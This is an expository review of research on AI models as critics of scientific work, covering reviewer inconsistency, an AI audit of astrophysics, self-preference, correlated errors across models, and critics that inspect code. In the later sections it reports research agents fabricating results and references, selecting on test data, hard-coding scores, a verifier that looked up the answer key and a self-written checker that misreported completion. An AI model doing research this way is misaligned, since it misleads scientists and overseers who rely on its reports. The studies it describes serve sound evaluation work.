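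Scores also depend heavily on which model gives them. At Agents4Science, a 2025 conference at which AI systems were the main authors and reviewers, three models scored 253 papers from 1 to 6 with identical instructions. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.23 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 79 papers that human experts also scored, GPT-5 differed from the humans by 0.91 points on average and Gemini by 2.73. Newer models also disagree. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six models rated the same 150 papers, and the share they rated "weak accept" or higher ranged from 7% to 99%. For comparison, ICLR accepted 27.4% of its valid submissions that year.

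The mistakes the models caught in the Agents4Science reviews were contradictions within a paper, like the ones Clanuwat planted. One model noticed that a paper gave an R² of 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. All three noticed mismatches between another paper's abstract and its contents, including conflicting claims about which gene best indicated a patient's prognosis. Gemini called a third paper "technically flawless", but the human reviewer noticed that it left out a complete analysis of the three datasets, and suspected that the authors had either not finished or had reported only the good results.

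### Ten reviews of the same paper

An AI critic that judges the same paper differently from one run to the next can't be right every time. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports an experiment by Zongrui Yang and others at the University of Auckland, published on 14 October 2026. They had several models each review 200 ICLR papers ten times under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. GPT-6 Sol was the steadiest, giving the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30%. All ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model.

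Voss argues that a reviewer who gives a paper 6 one week and 7 the next has failed at the most basic task. This seems too severe, because giving a paper the same score in all ten reviews is a demanding standard. If a model gives a paper its usual score 94.5% of the time, and each review is independent, the chance that all ten agree is 0.945¹⁰, or 57%. The headline figure is therefore compatible with a model that departs from its usual score about once in 18 reviews. These departures probably cluster on papers near the boundary between two scores, where a human would hesitate between them.

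Human committees are much less stable. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, twice sent some submissions to two separate committees. As *APRES* (2026) recounts, about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had repeated the process. *APRES* ran a similar experiment with committees of older models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found them more consistent than the human ones. It concludes that the model committees give a more reliable signal of a paper's quality, but consistency alone doesn't show this, because a critic that gave every paper a 6 would also be perfectly consistent.

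Jev, one of the reviewers in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, comes close to that. It rated 99% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, and its two ratings of the same paper differed only 5% of the time. When *Into the Unknown* had two models grade its submissions four times, GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of them the same overall grade every time, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. But GPT-6 Astra never passed a submission at both of the first two stages, so part of its consistency at the later stages came from failing everything.

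Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on the individual requirements in the same test, at 94.9% against 89.7% for those specific to each research problem. Its overall grades varied more because a submission had to meet every requirement at a stage, so one changed verdict on a borderline item could reverse the result. The same is likely when developers use a strict list of conditions to decide whether to release a report. Running the critic several times and taking the majority verdict, as *Into the Unknown* did, reduces the random variation but not any consistent bias.

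Identical scores can also come with different objections. Over eight runs on SPOT, the models rarely found the same errors again. Pooling the runs would therefore have raised recall, but it would also have combined the false alarms from all eight.

### An audit of astrophysics

In November 2026, a widely shared post announced that an AI audit had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics, most of them still uncorrected. The audit, which used Claude Opus 5.5, appeared on Casey Handmer's website. According to the post, the audit indexed about 150,000 papers, checked 50,000, and ran progressively more thorough checks on thousands more.

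*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026), by a computer scientist who works with astronomers, shows that these totals come from different procedures. The check on some 50,000 papers was a shallow search for plagiarism, retractions, leftover chatbot text and similar signs, and it found very little. The 872 errors came from a deeper check of 659 papers, made up of the 200 most cited and others added in a later pass.

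Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, examined a few of the audit's claims about papers he knew. The first on the list concerned a 2015 paper that used simulations to study how a galaxy's mass relates to its heavy-element content. According to the audit, the simulations matched the observed history of this relation only because the comparison mixed different calibrations, the formulas used to estimate heavy-element content from a galaxy's light. Torrey thought it was perhaps generous to say that the simulations matched the observations, but he found that the evidence supported the statement and that it was not an error. The audit's proposed correction relied on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid doing because each one is known to be uncertain. Torrey had no obvious reason to protect the original claim, since he is also an author of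 a paper the audit listed as challenging it.

Torrey also looked at the fourth item, an allegation that a method for simulating supernovae does not conserve momentum exactly, although its developers had claimed that it does. Durrett concludes that many of the 872 "errors" are the AI's own mistakes, that experts could spot these quickly, and that people spent their time correcting the AI.

A few claims, chosen because a specialist happened to know the papers, cannot establish the audit's precision. Some of the 872 claimed errors may well be real, and Durrett supports the aim of using AI to correct the literature. The auditors could estimate the precision by having specialists check a random sample of the claims. With a sample of 100, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way.

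Until they do, the total means little, because an audit on this scale would produce a long list of objections even if the papers contained no errors. Suppose each of the 659 papers makes 20 claims that a model can check, or 13,180 in all. A false-alarm rate of 6.6% would then yield about 870 mistaken objections. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, made the same point about a different AI-assisted audit, which looked for fabricated references. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, she said that confidence depends less on the headline number than on how the auditors designed and validated the system. Those auditors had at least validated their method on 500 records.

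Other audits have gone better. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reported in August that agents were proving good at finding faults in decades-old papers. The mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas of interest. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), he reports that it flagged a mistake in five of them and that all five mistakes were real. Five out of five is still compatible with a precision as low as 55%, and it does not show how many mistakes the AI missed.

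One of the five papers was Castillo-Ramirez's own. He had wondered for some time whether a calculation in its last section was entirely correct, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol identified a specific mistake in the proof of a theorem there. Such an objection is easy to judge in mathematics because a proof either handles a case correctly or does not. Torrey, by contrast, had to know which calibrations astronomers trust. Castillo-Ramirez also checked every flag himself before reporting any of them.

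## Does a fresh session, a different model or a panel give better criticism?

Since a single critic misses many errors, developers often add a second. How much this helps depends on whether the second critic misses the same errors as the first. If two critics find shares *r*₁ and *r*₂ of the errors, and both find a share *c*, then together they find

*r*₁ + *r*₂ − *c*.

Suppose two critics each find 60% of the errors. If their misses are independent, their findings overlap on 36% of the errors (0.6 × 0.6), and together they find 84%. If the overlap is 50% of the errors, together they find 70%. If they find exactly the same errors, the total stays at 60%.

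Two critics that each find 60% of errors will rarely find 84% together, even if they have nothing in common, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose half of the errors are easy, and each critic finds 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. If their misses are independent within each half, together they find 99% of the easy errors and 51% of the hard ones, or 75% in total. A total below 84% therefore doesn't prove that the critics share a bias.

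A second critic also raises false alarms of its own. A developer could act only on objections that both critics raise. If the critics err independently, and each has a 10% false-alarm rate and 60% recall, this would reduce the false-alarm rate to 1% but would also reduce recall to 36%.

### Four kinds of independence

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, distinguishes four ways in which a critic can be independent of the model that produced the work:

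- Context: the critic works in a new conversation and cannot see the one that produced the work. If the critic is the same model, this is a fresh-session review.
- Time: it reviews the work in a single pass, with no memory of earlier reviews.
- Structure: nothing in its role encourages it to defer to the author.
- Model: it is a different model, usually from another developer.

A scaffold can assign criticism to a separate stage without making that stage independent. In an earlier pilot, Song gave the jobs of worker, verifier and director to separate stages, but the later stages could see the earlier conclusions and just confirmed them.

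Developers must also decide whether to show the critic the original request. A critic that sees only the work has to judge it on its merits rather than check it against a list of requirements, but it cannot tell when the agent has skipped an experiment the request called for.

### Two reviews of the same work

Song tested these kinds of independence on the 30 pieces of work from *Cross-Context Review*, which contain 150 planted errors. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30. The experiment had ten review conditions and 900 sessions. Critics in new conversations saw the work but not the original request. A program matched the critics' objections to the planted errors by location and keywords. The table gives percentages for six of the ten conditions. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high.

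| Critic | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, in the original conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude, reviewing again in that conversation | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| Claude, in a new conversation | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2 | 23.9 | 27.0 |

Only the repeated review's F1 differed significantly from the fresh session's. The repeated review may have scored low partly because its instructions told Claude to concentrate on parts it had not criticised before. The fresh session beat the original conversation by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. Song had earlier reported a clear benefit from a new conversation, but that analysis used only the first of three runs, the only one in which the fresh session scored highest of the four same-model conditions.

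The second model made more difference when Song combined reviews. In the first run, a fresh Claude session found 56 errors. Adding another fresh Claude session raised the total to 64 (42.7%), while adding GPT-5.4 raised it to 85 (56.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0). Across all three runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and pairs of Claude sessions found 30.0% to 42.7%, so both first-run figures are at the top of their range.

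GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better critic rather than because it was a different model. It found 64 errors by itself, as many as the two Claude sessions together. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, compared with 82 for the mixed pair on the same work, and that difference could be chance. A clearer test would also have GPT-5.4 write the work and Claude review it.

The two models also tended to miss the same errors. If their misses had been independent, the mixed pair would have found about 96 errors rather than 85. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third critic raised the total only to 87.

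Song also measured the overlap between pairs of critics, which is the share of errors found by either critic that both found. It averaged 52% between two fresh Claude sessions and 60% between a fresh session and a review in the original conversation. It was 46% between a fresh Claude session and GPT-5.4. Starting a new conversation therefore seems to have had little effect on which errors Claude found, and switching to a different model seems to have had a modest effect.

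Which critic was better also depended on the type of work. On code, the fresh Claude session had an F1 of 40.7%, against 29.8% for GPT-5.4 with the same prompt. On documentation, GPT-5.4 scored 40.7% and the Claude session 24.5%. A different model also has different gaps in its knowledge. By a rough keyword count, 136 of the other models' 1,995 false alarms were claims that a tool or feature in Claude's work did not exist.

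The evidence for these comparisons is weak. The Claude reviews survive only as transcriptions by the session that ran the experiment. Song excluded one run because 92% of its objections appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, and treats the remaining Claude records as unverified. The matching program may also have biased the results towards the other models. The planted errors were described in Korean, but 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have missed some correct objections. When Song repeated the comparison on public data from older models, a mixed pair found 0.5 points more errors than a same-model pair, which is indistinguishable from no gain.

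### A critic that reads the author's reasoning

In Song's experiment, the other models never saw the conversation that produced the work, but *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested critics that had read the first model's reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B answered multiple-choice questions that contained a misleading cue, such as a statement that most people had chosen a particular option. A second model then read Qwen's reasoning and answer before giving the final answer.

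Kimi-K2.5 answered 87.5% of the questions correctly by itself despite the majority cue, but only 40.0% after reading Qwen's reasoning. When the cue was an expert endorsement, Kimi's audit produced 50.0% correct answers, fewer than the 66.5% that Qwen achieved with no audit. GPT-4o was a good auditor for both cues, but when the cue was the user's own opinion, its audit left accuracy at 64.0%, slightly below Qwen's unaudited 65.5%. GLM-5's audit raised accuracy to 89.0% for that cue.

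A developer therefore cannot pick an auditor by how well it resists misleading cues when it works alone. Wang and colleagues chose an auditor for each of the four kinds of cue and reached 88.4% accuracy overall, compared with 80.5% without an audit. But this requires knowing which kind of cue is present, and that information is usually unavailable to a research system. They also used only one first model, and a different one might have misled Kimi less. Still, the drop from 87.5% to 40.0% is a good reason to have a critic assess the evidence before it reads the author's interpretation.

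### Does a model favour its own work?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that models could recognise their own news summaries and tended to prefer them, and that better recognition went with a stronger preference. This suggested that models favour a text because they recognise it as their own. If so, a new conversation would not remove the bias, because the model could recognise its own style without seeing the earlier conversation. But the correlation does not prove this explanation, since a model might prefer a certain style whoever wrote it.

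A simpler explanation for some of the preference is quality, since a model that writes better summaries than its rivals should prefer its own. Later researchers therefore used questions with known answers and counted only the cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this test is still unfair. A question is probably hard for a judge that answered it wrongly, so the judge may be unable to tell which answer is right and may choose almost at random. Some of those choices will favour its own answer.

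To separate self-preference from poor judgement, the study replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Any remaining preference for the wrong answer could not be self-preference, so it was subtracted from the original figure. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average of 33.5% of its vote and other models' wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more, so it showed no bias towards itself.

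Roytburg and colleagues applied this correction to four earlier studies, using 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

The self-preference that remains after the correction may matter more in capable models. Roytburg and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen2.5 on open-ended requests. After the correction, the three smallest models showed no self-preference, while the three largest showed 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points, in order of size. The uncorrected measure showed the opposite trend, falling from 49.8% for the smallest model to 22.3% for the largest. The test covered one model family and one dataset, and three other models decided by vote which response was better. Even the largest of these models is weak by late-2026 standards, so the trend may not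 continue in stronger models.

Differences in quality can also look like bias in real peer review. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, reviewers who used AI rated papers written without AI 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and papers written with AI 0.63 points higher. This apparent favouritism towards AI-assisted papers disappeared once Sharma and colleagues controlled for quality, because AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak.

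A research system also has to accept corrections to its own work. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, using instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. They collected 85 drafts that broke such an instruction, each with an edit that the program confirmed would fix it. The model that wrote the draft decided whether to accept the edit, still in its original conversation, and a different model also decided whether to accept it, in a new conversation.

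Models rejected 15.3% of the good edits to their own drafts and other models rejected 20.4%, so the models were no more defensive than outside critics. The difference was −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). However, the models differed greatly in strictness, and outside critics rejected between 8.8% and 43.6% of the edits, depending on whose draft it was. Guey and Bougault therefore describe the bias as "weak or absent", rather than proven absent.

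When an author did reject an edit, it nearly always cited a fault in the edit. For example, one edit added a required name to a limerick but broke the rhyme scheme. The program would have missed the broken rhyme, so some of these rejections may have been right.

The experiment used mid-tier models and told them exactly what to change. An agent that has to judge whether its own experiment supports a broad conclusion has much more room for bias, and this test doesn't show how it would behave. Replacing the author with another critic could also help even if self-preference isn't the problem, because the author may lack the knowledge to see its mistake.

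### Errors that models share

Changing the critic helps less if models from different developers make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models with the same developer or architecture had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. The most accurate critic available may therefore be among the most likely to share the errors of the model it is checking.

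*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) suggests a less worrying explanation, that models agree mostly because of how difficult the questions are. On 27,842 questions, the typical agreement between models was 0.498 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. After accounting for each question's estimated difficulty, the typical remaining correlation was −0.018, or almost nothing. A separate test of ten models did find a small remaining correlation between families.

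Difficulty explains why two models fail on the same question, but not by itself why they choose the same wrong answer, although they might all find the same option tempting. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. In a research system, a critic with different training could help if shared training causes the errors. If some flaws are hard for every current model, another critic of the same ability will probably miss them too, as in the example of easy and hard errors.

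Zinner also found that which models failed together had almost nothing to do with who developed them, so counting vendors is a poor way to measure independence. In one stress test, severe conflicts in the scaffold's instructions made joint failures 4.3 times as common. Giving every critic the same confusing prompt may therefore cause them all to fail at once.

### What a panel of eight is worth

Averaging the scores of several critics removes some of their individual errors but none of the errors they share. If all the critics are equally accurate and their scoring errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* critics is as accurate as the average of

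*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The table gives this number for three values of ρ.

| Critics on the panel | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

With a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of critics would be worth only about three independent ones. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes the same limit for a leaderboard of 20 models scored by a jury. The winner's score is usually too high, partly because of luck. Adding judges reduces this overstatement but can't remove the part that comes from what the judges have in common.

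In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues tested panels of up to eight models from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. A single model matched human scores about as well as another human did, but all eight together were equivalent to only 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans. Their written criticism also overlapped, which helps explain why the full panel missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that humans raised.

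The study counts any departure from human opinion as an error, so if all eight models correctly saw a strength that the humans had missed, that would be a shared error. Some of the weaknesses that humans raised may also have been trivial or wrong, and the main measure gives the models no credit for real weaknesses that only they noticed. This limitation is serious because King and Worthington found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts. The results are stronger evidence that the models resemble one another than that they are wrong.

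Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that when the models on a panel read one another's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human scores. In another part of the study, nine models each acted as the final decision-maker. All nine disagreed with the conference's real decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. Some of this difference is to be expected, because the conference had based its decisions on those human reviews.

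Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including a more diverse panel, prompts that pointed out missed weaknesses and instructions not to conform. None restored independent judgement while also improving the panel's scores. Wei and colleagues still consider AI reviews useful for raising concerns, but advise against letting a panel score papers without a human. A research system could follow this advice by having its critics write separately and then checking each objection, rather than averaging their verdicts or letting them negotiate.

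Another way to diversify a panel is to give one model several roles. Song had three models review two software libraries as an attacker, a defender and a designer. Their findings overlapped by an average of 23% when the role changed and 15% when the model changed. Nobody checked whether the findings were real flaws, so some of this variety could come from false alarms.

Critics that judge papers in similar ways are also easier to fool all at once. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of ICLR submissions and found that the AI reviewers agreed with one another too much. It also found that asking a language model to rewrite a paper could raise the paper's scores significantly. An agent that rewards itself for passing review could learn to raise its scores this way without improving its research, and a larger panel would offer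 little protection if every member favoured the same style.

Human reviewers could provide the missing independence, but their reviews are becoming more alike too. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) finds that reviews of the same paper increasingly make the same points, even when a detector flags none of them as AI-written. It is unclear how much of this comes from AI use the detector missed. A person who asks a model for its opinion before reading the paper may add little to a panel that already includes that model.

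## What changes when the critic can inspect and run the code?

A larger panel does not help if the paper contains no sign of the flaw. Suppose an agent trains 20 versions of a model, scores them all on the test data and reports the best one. Its paper describes one model with one good score, as it would if the agent had trained only that model. Data leakage, in which information about the test answers gets into training, is just as hard to see. The paper describes the training and test sets as separate whether or not the code kept them apart. An agent can also describe a method that its code never runs. The evidence for all three faults is in the artifacts and the trajectory, so a critic needs access to both.

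### Four pitfalls in two systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for such faults in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. They invented a task that no model could have read about. Each system had to build a classifier that learns a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows of coloured shapes, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red".

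One study tested for leakage by randomly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels. A classifier that has learned the rule perfectly then scores about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score suggests that it had access to the test labels. The AI Scientist reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. These scores arose because the system had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself, not because of leakage. Its papers sometimes failed to mention the replacement.

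To test for selective reporting, Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each project and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system should not use test scores to choose what to report, so its choices should have stayed the same. Before the change, The AI Scientist never chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores. Afterwards it chose that candidate 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory's figure rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems were therefore selecting partly on the test data, which inflates the reported score.

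The other two pitfalls were choosing easy benchmarks and choosing metrics that make the results look better. When The AI Scientist could see the best existing score on each benchmark, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it could not. Agent Laboratory usually just took the first four benchmarks on the list. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system chose metrics to make its results look better, although the order of the metrics in the prompt affected the choice.

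They then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect each pitfall in 200 projects, half of which contained it. The table gives percentages.

| Pitfall | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5 | 72.5 | 52 | 42 |
| Data leakage | 45.5 | 80.0 | 56 | 22 |
| Misused metrics | 49.0 | 73.5 | 44 | 29 |
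| Selective reporting | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25 | 27 |
| Overall | 51.4 | 74.0 | 44 | 30 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the paper alone barely helped the critic. Detection of leakage improved most, probably because the code shows directly how the agent split the data. Leakage and misused metrics were rare in the systems' real output, so the researchers planted many of these examples by editing the code and logs. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

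With full access, the critic caught 78% of the faulty projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, about 22% of the critic's objections would be right, compared with 11% when it saw only the paper. The critic was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model even by 2025 standards, so a stronger model would presumably do better.

### Papers that look better than their files

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write 117 computer-science papers using a simple scaffold called ResearchArena. They first scored the papers with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI reviewer that sees only the manuscript. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 average for human submissions to ICLR 2025.

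This reviewer scored accepted human-written papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, whereas human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher. Some of that difference is inevitable, because the human scores helped decide which papers the conference accepted.

The AI reviewer also favoured papers that openly described how limited their work was. One paper by the agent Codex, described in its title as a "12-item" pilot, scored 6.3, while accepted human papers averaged 5.59. Another, a case study of a benchmark that the agent had failed to build, scored 6.2. Being open about these limits is better than exaggerating, but 12 items are still too few for a strong test. An agent that learned to score well with this reviewer could narrow its claims instead of improving its experiments.

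The three agents then reviewed all the papers with read-only access to the code, logs and results. Average scores fell by 0.42 to 0.86 points, depending on which agent had written the papers. This drop does not measure the effect of access, because the reviewers had also changed. On the same 117 papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.89 and Kimi Code gave 5.69, so a different mix of reviewers could have raised the scores.

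The stronger evidence comes from the researchers, who worked in pairs to check every paper against its files. Results or settings did not match the files in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. False references appeared in 8%, 36% and 72%, respectively. The agents used models from early 2026 or before. The wide range suggests that fabrication depends heavily on the model.

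In one paper, on compilers, Claude Code claimed to have used 87 benchmarks, but the files supported only 20. Although instructed to compare the paper with the files, the AI reviewers gave it an average score of 5.33, well above Claude Code's overall average of 4.6. A critic with access to the evidence may not look at it closely, or may give a serious mismatch too little weight.

A critic who only runs the code can miss made-up results. In a paper by Kimi Code on adapting image classifiers, the code contained the desired scores as constants and generated each "result" by drawing random numbers around them. A rerun would produce much the same results as the paper, so a critic would have to read the code to see that the scores did not come from a model.

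### A journal run by agents

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, reports the largest experiment on agents that check one another's work. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes how 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories shared a preprint server and chat rooms for twelve weeks. The human operators set the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies and linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. Most of the experiments involved fairly small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, the papers, code, reviews and chat logs are public.

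In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents made a total of 32 public corrections to their own claims before publication, often within hours of announcing a result. It is unclear how many of the other 42 had something to correct. The incentives may have encouraged these corrections. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited both equally often, and only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

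One laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research* in the final week. Its reviews cost less than four cents each. The referees, which were also agents, read only the text of each submission. When they stopped work because the journal had run out of credit, the agent serving as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it had found a gap between the code and the claims in all three:

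- One study's verifier looked up the answer key.
- Another study's prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
- The third study's script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. The agent was able to find the leak, but it did not check its paper until after the warning.

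The journal also tested how well its text-only referees could judge a correction. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. In the editor's words, the referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Only 11 of their 21 objections applied to broken drafts, barely better than chance. Some of the repeated objections may have been fair, since a study can still be weak after its author admits the weakness. But if referees object equally to both versions, an agent gains nothing by disclosing a weakness.

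### Turning criticisms into scripts

A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' comments into scripts and ran these on the data the agents had deposited. For example, if a referee objects that a gain comes from a single unusual task, a script can remove that task and recalculate the result, so the authors and the referee no longer have to argue about whether the objection matters.

The scripts overturned the headline conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had labelled major (49%) and 24 of the 120 they had labelled minor (20%). The labels were informative, but an agent that responded only to major criticisms would have missed almost a quarter of the 101 that overturned the conclusion.

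Running the code makes an imprecise critic much more useful. A critic that is wrong half the time does a lot of damage when the system has to judge objections by argument alone, but if the system can test each objection with a script in a few minutes, the false alarms waste only computing time. The scripts may contain mistakes, though, and a few badly flawed papers could account for many of the overturned conclusions. A script also cannot test an objection that requires data nobody has collected.

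Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than that of humans. Two Gemini models scored 202 agent papers about two points higher for rigour than similar human preprints, on a ten-point scale, but this evidence is weaker than it sounds because the models too read only the text. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones, so the replication process may matter more than whether the authors are agents.

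### The right number from the wrong experiment

The agents in *Into the Unknown* had harder problems and, in some cases, newer models. Scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers and set out the conditions that each study had to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15, with the conditions in front of them and no time limit. A judge based on GPT-6 Astra then checked the resulting 135 papers, with their code and logs, at three gates:

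- Integrity: the agent did the work it describes, and its numbers match the records.
- Completeness: the submission includes everything the task required.
- Sufficiency: the study meets the scientist's standard for success.

Only 21 submissions passed the integrity gate, of which 11 came from GPT-6 Astra, six from GPT-5.6 Sol and four from Claude Opus 5.5. One of the 21 was also complete. None met the scientist's standard, so none passed all three gates. If submissions had to meet only 90% of the conditions at a gate rather than all of them, GPT-6 Astra would pass the integrity gate on 13 of its 15 papers and meet the scientist's standard on four.

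The judge and the most successful agent used the same model, so the judge may have favoured submissions from its own model. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions. It passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge had passed six. Both judges rated the submissions from OpenAI's models as the most honest, so such favouritism is unlikely to explain that result, but the number that pass depends on the judge.

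Of the 114 submissions that failed on integrity, 90 had a mismatch between the paper and the code, and 85 reported numbers that contradicted the records. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 211 reported results by hand and found 53 that the files did not support. Six of the 53 were missing from the files altogether, and the other 47 were real numbers from the wrong experiment, measurement or run. One agent reported the baseline's score as its own method's. Another wrote that its method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, but the 1.57 in its files was a time in seconds.

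A program that only searches the files for each number will miss most of these errors. In the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled, this kind of search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. SAGE's check blanks out any table entry that does not match a measured value, and it can fail in the same way.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the context. Let *C* be the set of words around the number in the paper, and *E* the set of words in the label and file path of a matching value. The score is

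|*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|),

where the vertical bars mean the number of words in a set. Suppose there are nine words around the number and four in the label, and three of them are the same. There are then ten different words in total, and the score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or 0.32. The program certifies a number if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of nearby decoy numbers in the same context. For a reported value of 0.8749, the decoys include 0.8747 and 0.8751. They guard against a false number that happens to match something in the files.

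Of the 85 numbers that the program certified, 78 had the right source. But it certified only about a third of the properly supported numbers, and most of the numbers it did not certify were also correct, so a refusal is a reason to look more closely, not evidence of a mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 95% of the supported numbers from the same evidence, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven. Among the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had not used to tune any method, the program and Claude both accepted 52, of which 51 were correct.

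An agent's own checking program can also repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 kept relying on a checker it had written itself. It had left one of two planned sizes out of the script that launched its experiments, and it built the checker from that script's list instead of the original plan. The checker reported that all 41 experiments were complete, although four of the planned ones had never run.

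### What running the code cannot check

Rerunning the forecasting code would reproduce the 22.4% margin over the broken LSTM because the arithmetic was right, even though the comparison was meaningless. Running the code also cannot reveal a missing comparison. One data-cleaning paper that Zhang and colleagues examined closely resembled an earlier study, ShapleyPipe, but neither cited it nor included a comparison with it.

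Experts' assessments of *Into the Unknown* suggest that a judge with access to the files is less reliable on more scientific questions. The scientists read three papers based on their own work without knowing which agent had written each one. The judge agreed with all 41 of their comments on whether the papers had achieved the goal of the follow-up, but no submission met the scientists' standard, so this result does not show whether the judge can recognise a success. Among the comments that its list of conditions covered, the judge agreed with 83% of those on major weaknesses and 64% of those on scientific quality and impact. The list covered only 75% of the comments on quality and impact.

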